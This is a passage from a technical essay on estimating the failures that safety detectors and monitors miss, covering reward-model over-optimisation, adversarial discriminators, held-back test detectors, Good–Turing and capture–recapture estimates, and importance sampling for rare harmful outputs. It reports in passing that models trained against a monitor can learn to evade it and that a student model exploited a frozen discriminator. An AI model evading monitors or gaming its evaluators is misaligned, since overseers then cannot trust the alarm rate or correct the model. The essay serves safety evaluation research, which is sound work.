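Wolf and colleagues studied a gentler version, in which developers collect new preferences on the latest generator's outputs and retrain the reward model each round. Over-optimisation decreased, but some remained after four rounds, and the improvements levelled off after three. Training on the preferences from every round worked best. Quality collapsed beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed above its starting level in later rounds.

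They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which moved apart again at high divergence in every round. Average scores can hide this mismatch. A generator over-optimised in an early round did not recover when training continued from it, so restarting from the original generator each round was the most reliable approach.

### Does it help to keep training the discriminator?

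A GAN's discriminator retrains continually, so it might catch each new failure as the generator starts producing it. In an argument about this on an online AI alignment forum, one side pointed out that GANs and similar models generate convincing faces without leaving out anything important, and took this as evidence that machine learning can capture complex concepts such as human values.

Their opponents replied that drawing a typical face is much easier than reliably recognising faces among images optimised for a high score. They said the image with the highest possible discriminator score would probably look bizarre, and predicted that the faces would become strange if developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The first side answered that developers could improve the generator and discriminator together and keep the outputs close to typical examples. The opponents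 objected that this closeness limits how good the outputs can become.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) tested the prediction about freezing the discriminator on text. Ye and colleagues trained a small "student" model to imitate GPT-5 Chat, using a discriminator that learned to tell the student's responses from GPT-5's. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

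This happens partly because the ideal discriminator's score depends, as in an ordinary GAN, on the ratio of an output's probability in the reference data to its probability among the generator's outputs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this training objective, the score is the logarithm of that ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the undetected failures make up 0.031% of both the reference data and the generator's initial outputs. If their share of the generator's outputs grows to one half, the ideal score for acceptable outputs becomes 8.1 higher than the score for failures. The discriminator also gets many more failures to learn from. A batch of 256 outputs would contain one about 8% of the time at the start, but about 128 after the shift.

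This correction depends on a GAN automatically labelling every generated output as fake, whereas a detector of harmful outputs needs somebody to recognise each failure. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs would never see the undetected failures, however common they became. If a failure made up half of the unflagged outputs, reviewers who also read ten of those at random would almost certainly see it, though they might not recognise it.

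Continual training also makes the discriminator prone to the forgetting seen in GANs. To reduce this, Ma and colleagues used replay, filling half of each batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. With replay, the discriminator's accuracy on new outputs fell below chance once during training, compared with six times without it, and the students improved by one to two percentage points.

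Telling two models apart is also a different task from telling good outputs from bad. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that training a discriminator to tell a student from its teacher favours giving all the student's responses to a prompt the same score, when their average score is held fixed. A failure detector must instead score a generator's failures differently from its acceptable outputs.

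Some evidence favours adversarially trained discriminators. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the discriminator from its GANPO method with an ordinary reward model on very random text. At two levels of randomness, the discriminator's scores correlated with a stronger judge's at 0.59 and 0.52, while the reward model's correlated at 0.14 and −0.50. This shows that the discriminator handles unusual text better, but the text was not optimised to fool either model.

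Another forum discussion concerned a proposal for leagues of evaluators. An evaluator would learn what people want from a fixed set of good examples and a growing set of bad ones supplied by an improving agent. A critic objected that many standards could fit the original examples, and that nothing guarantees the evaluator will learn the intended one. The proposer admitted uncertainty, noting that GAN images look much more like real images than random noise does but still have visible flaws.

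The experiments support continually training the discriminator rather than freezing it, but they don't resolve the critic's objection. Ye and colleagues could get GPT-5's responses to as many prompts as they liked, so the student always had a standard to imitate. The proposed evaluator would have only a fixed set of good examples, and adding bad examples can't show how to judge cases that people haven't judged.

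### Training signal, filter or held-back test

Developers can use the same detector in three ways, with different effects on the failures it misses.

Using the detector as a training signal changes what the generator produces. In the 1,000-kind example, the detected failures may disappear while the undetected ones grow from 0.031% of outputs to half or more. The alarm rate falls to zero whether training removes the failures or replaces them with undetected ones, so it can't be used to tell which happened. Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch.

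**As a filter**, the detector blocks outputs without changing the generator. The undetected failures stay at 0.031%, because the filter removes only the 0.069% of outputs it flags. Filtering becomes a form of optimisation if the system draws many outputs and keeps the one with the best score, or if an outside attacker keeps trying until something gets through. A filter adds little protection if developers have already trained the generator against the same detector, since the remaining failures are the ones the detector misses.

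A second detector held back as a test can reveal a shift that the training detector misses, because it affects neither the generator nor its outputs. Suppose it catches 30% of the failures that the training detector misses. If those missed failures grew from 0.03% of outputs before training to half of all outputs, the share of outputs on which they trigger the second detector would rise from 0.009% to 15%. But if both detectors were trained on the same examples, they may miss the same kinds of failures, and the second would then show no change.

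A detector held back from training loses some of its independence whenever developers act on its results. If one training run in 1,000 produces a generator that evades the detector, choosing the best-scoring of 20 runs selects such a generator about 2% of the time. Selecting among runs exerts much weaker pressure than training on the score directly, but the pressure grows each time developers discard a run that fails the test and try again.

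## How can one estimate the failures that no test has found?

A held-back detector reveals only the failures it recognises. To look for others, people can label a random sample of the outputs the detector passed. They will often find no failures, but even that result limits how many can remain.

### Labelling what the detector passed

Suppose a share $p$ of the passed outputs are failures. The chance that $n$ random ones contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound:

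$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the bound 3/$n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels with no failures. If reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/$n$, and they need about 47,000 labels in total to support the same claim.

The bound also sets a minimum for the share of all failures that the detector flags. Suppose a detector correctly flags failures that make up 0.1% of outputs, and reviewers find none among 30,000 outputs it passed. The bound on missed failures is then 0.01% of outputs, so the detector flags at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of all failures. The missed failures, up to 9% of the total, could be of one kind or a thousand. In the example with 1,000 kinds, the rarest occurs once in 7.5 million outputs, so reviewers would need to label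 about 22 million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

These estimates assume that the reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles from 3/$n$ to 6/$n$. Redwood Research's labellers disagreed about 39 in every 10,000 ordinary snippets, so when the failure rate is around 1 in 10,000, labelling errors can matter more than sample size.

### Estimating the missing mass

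One can use the failures already found to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of failure that do not appear in the sample. If $N_1$ kinds appear exactly once among $n$ failures, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is $N_1/n$. For example, if 40 kinds appear exactly once among 500 failures, the estimate is that about 8% of further failures would be of new kinds.

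To see why this works, set aside one of the 500 failures and check whether its kind appears among the other 499. If we do this for every failure in turn, exactly 40 turn out to be new. The averages over many samples confirm the argument:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

Each term on the left is slightly larger, so the estimate is a little too high on average. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, bound this bias by $1/n$. Random error is a bigger problem. They cite a result that the mean squared error is at least about $0.608/n$ for the least favourable distribution. With 500 failures, that is a typical error of at least about 3.5 percentage points.

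In the 1,000-kind example, a random sample of 500 failures would contain about 210 kinds, 147 of them only once. The estimated missing mass would be 29%, which is correct. The sample would also lack 79% of the kinds, but one couldn't infer this from the estimate, because the 29% of failures that belong to unseen kinds could be divided among a few hundred kinds or many millions.

The missing mass also differs from the share of failures that a detector misses, because a detector trained on the 500 failures may recognise some new kinds and still miss some old ones. If all 500 failures came from the detector's own alarms, the estimate would cover only new kinds that the detector will flag, not kinds that it always misses. If reviewers treated every differently worded failure as its own kind, all 500 would appear once and the estimate would be 100%.

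### What software testers have learned

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Ecologists use the insects they catch in a rainforest to estimate how many species they have not caught. Böhme treats each input as an insect, and the path the input takes through the code might be its species.

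If a fuzzer has found no error, an input that exposes one would belong to a new species. The next input is therefore no more likely to expose an error than to belong to a new species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new species as an upper bound on the chance of an error. When inputs are independent, the 3/$n$ rule gives a tighter bound if more than three species have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach.

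Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But the fuzzer's inputs were not independent, because it learned from inputs that had reached new code, as automated red-team attackers learn from near misses. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of discovering a specific error then rises over time. An estimate that ignores this rise can be too low, so they propose estimators that account for it.

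Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply Good–Turing estimation to defects found by people who try software before its release. They call $N_1/n$ a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user encounters a defect the testers did not. The bound is conservative on average, but their simulation of a program with 20 defects, each equally likely to be encountered, shows that this guarantees little for a single sample.

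| Encounters in sample | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed upper bound was below the true value in 47% of samples. The 89% in the last row arises almost entirely because all 20 defects appeared in about 89% of those samples, which left no missing mass to underestimate. When one defect is absent, the missing mass is 5%, and the estimate reaches 5% only if five other defects appear exactly once, but on average only 0.6 do. So with 100 encounters, the estimate is nearly always too low when a defect is missing.

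A bound that holds for individual samples needs a margin for random error. For independent samples from any distribution, the missing mass is below

$$\frac{N_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 500 failures with 40 kinds seen once, the 95% limit is 29%, compared with an estimate of 8%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn that the data must record every encounter with a defect. People usually file one report per defect no matter how many users it affects, which makes common defects look rare. A red-team programme that pays only for new discoveries would distort the counts in the same way.

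They argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no special treatment, because no more users can reach the hidden defect than reach the one in front of it. This holds for the version tested but may not hold after a repair. If sign-in crashes for 30% of users and the developer fixes the crash, a defect just behind it could affect up to that 30%, even if the earlier estimate was zero.

### Comparing two detectors

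Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed failures from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two detectors check the same outputs, and people confirm that 80 of the first detector's flags and 60 of the second's are real failures. They have 48 failures in common. The first detector caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all failures, its 80 failures imply a total of

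$$\hat N = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 failures, so they missed about 8 of the estimated 100. Even if every assumption holds, the estimated total has a standard error of about 4, and the number missed could easily be 2 or 15.

The main assumption is that the detectors' misses are independent. If there were 50 more failures in a language that neither detector had learned, neither would flag any of them, so the counts of 80, 60 and 48 would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 150, and the detectors would have missed 58 failures instead of 8.

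The estimate can also be too low without a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 50 easy failures and 50 hard ones, and each detector independently catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 60, with 45 in common, which gives an estimated total of 80. Together they have found 75, so the estimate implies that they missed 5, but they missed 25. Most pairs of detectors probably have this problem to some extent, since a failure that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

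The estimate will instead be too high if developers train the second detector on failures that the first one missed, because the two will then catch fewer of the same failures than independent detectors would.

Of the automated attackers tested on PIAtlas, AutoPI found 31 techniques and the other three together found 28, including 25 that AutoPI also found. The same calculation estimates a total of 28 × 31/25, or about 35 techniques, of which the attackers had found 34. Neither figure can include techniques that the taxonomy leaves out.

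### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Counting methods work only if the sample contains failures. When failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, researchers use importance sampling, which makes the failure more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a failure occurs only when a prompt contains a certain word. One prompt in 1,000 contains the word, and one in 1,000 of those causes the failure. Ten thousand prompts that all contain the word produce about ten failures. Weighting each failure by 1/1,000 and dividing the total by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. Finding ten failures in ordinary prompts would take about ten million prompts.

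Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to the responses a model might give to a fixed request. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, sampled responses from it, and weighted each response by

$$\frac{\text{probability under the original model}}{\text{probability under the unsafe model}}$$

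The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Rare responses mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but when Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The unsafe version must produce the same failures as the original. If half of the original's failures are of a type that the unsafe version writes only once in a million responses, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain none of that type, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Ordinary sampling can't confirm very small estimates. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated a harmful-response probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², but their check used only 10,000 responses.

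*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often small models would choose a particular next token when given random strings of tokens. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

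Two of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), needs no example of the rare event. It splits the model's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

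Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find an input that triggers the failure, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash can be estimated by treating the output as random. The hidden triggers based on RSA-2048 pose a similar search problem. Wu and Hilton also note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it trains on the failures found. Training to lower an estimate like QLD's might also reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

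In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ranked the methods differently on the same tests. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that can handle zeros without this adjustment.

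They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event through a series of commoner ones:

1. Start with a large set of activations and score how close each comes to producing the target token.
2. Set a bar that a known share of them clears, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and change the copies at random, keeping only changes that stay above the bar.
4. Raise the bar and repeat until the survivors produce the target token.
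5. Multiply the shares that survived each step.

If half survive each step, 20 steps reach a probability of about one in a million. The new method was less biased than QLD, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD did better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily, so the choice between them depends on which type of error matters more. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method", partly because some of the activations it creates may not correspond to any real text.

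These experiments used models with one to four layers, and a single token defined each event. Estimating a detector's misses would require defining the event as "the output is harmful and the detector passes it". Identifying such events requires a judge that can detect failures the detector misses, and the estimate would still exclude any failure that both miss.

### Forecasting the worst request

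*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a small set of requests to a much larger one. For each request, the method measures the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. It then fits a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, relating $-\ln(-\ln p)$ to the logarithm of the share of requests that are at least as risky. Extending the line predicts the highest $p$ in a larger set.

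For example, suppose $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request is 16 in a set of 100 and 8 in a set of 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, it will be 4 for 10,000 requests and 2 for 100,000. The corresponding probabilities of failure are about 0.00001%, 0.03%, 1.8% and 14%. A model that looks safe on 1,000 requests could therefore fail often on the riskiest of 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

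Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts, making the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

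### Does the list of kinds stop growing?

A discovery curve shows how many kinds people have found after a given number of failures. Let $N_s$ be the number of kinds seen exactly $s$ times. A second sample of the same size should reveal about

$$N_1 - N_2 + N_3 - N_4 + \dots$$

new kinds. In the 1,000-kind example with 500 failures, this is 147 − 31 + 11 − 6 + …, or about 123. For a sample $t$ times as large, each $N_s$ gets an extra factor of $t^s$. At $t = 10$, one more or one fewer kind seen four times changes the forecast by 10,000, so statisticians reduce the weight of the later terms.

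*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used such a smoothed forecast to estimate how many theorems language models could name. GPT-4o named 702, and the forecast total was 1,189. When the count also included lemmas, laws and similar results, the model named 974 and the forecast rose to 2,410. Developers could forecast new kinds of failure in the same way, but their forecasts would also depend on what they count as a kind.

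Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a simple upper limit on the curve. Within a fixed use of a language model, such as reviewing one type of contract, they suggest that $T$ observed failures reveal at most

$$A + \sigma\ln T$$

kinds, until the list is complete. Using $\sigma = 1.85$, and assuming that discovery keeps close to this limit, five more kinds require about 15 times as many failures, and ten more require about 220 times as many. If this is right, developers could soon find nearly all the kinds that matter for a narrow use.

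The evidence for the formula is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues call it a postulate and base $\sigma$ on published lists of about 8 to 20 error categories, drawn from roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures. Each list gives only one point, which many curves could fit. For example, a list of 17 categories after 10,000 failures fits both $1.85\ln T$ and $0.17\sqrt{T}$, but after a million failures the first predicts about 26 kinds and the second 170. The researchers who made the lists also chose how finely to divide the errors, and people tend to prefer short lists. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that someone still needs to measure a discovery curve within a single use.

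They also note that if the frequencies of different kinds follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank, the number of kinds found usually follows a power law rather than a logarithm. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show that when frequency falls as rank to the power $-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, finding $D$ kinds takes a number of attempts proportional to $D^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, going from 20 kinds to 30 takes 2.25 times as many attempts, compared with 220 times as many failures under the logarithmic curve.

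Developers can use the Good–Turing counts to check which curve fits. The slope of the discovery curve is the chance that the next failure is of a new kind, which is about $N_1/T$. The logarithmic curve has a slope of $\sigma/T$, so $N_1$ should stay near $\sigma$, about two kinds, as the sample grows. On a square-root curve, about half of all the kinds found should have appeared only once. A team with 40 kinds seen only once among 500 failures is finding new kinds more than 20 times as fast as the logarithmic curve with $\sigma = 1.85$ predicts.

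### When future failures come from somewhere else

Every method in this section assumes that future failures will come from the same distribution as the test sample, or from one that differs from it in a known way. Ordinary changes in use can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most harmful of 25 versions raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A test containing only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk.

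Retraining also breaks the assumption. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a loop in which a generator trains on its own accepted outputs, much as an automated attacker trains on its successes. In their model, if accepted outputs gain 0.5 in log-probability each round relative to an undiscovered one, their relative odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, in ten rounds. The generator then repeats itself, few kinds appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls. The estimate is correct for what that generator will produce next, but the undiscovered kinds still exist and another attacker may find them.

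If no input becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most $k$. A bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000 when $k$ is 10. But if an adversary sends the same successful input every time, and that input made up one in a billion of the test distribution, $k$ is a billion and the 30,000 clean labels give no useful bound.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating risk on a distribution that gives some probability to every input a model could receive after release. An attacker's chosen input might have a probability of $10^{-30}$ under such a distribution. To rule out failure on that input, developers would have to show that the total probability of failure is below $10^{-30}$, but the published tests on small models go down only to about $10^{-9}$.
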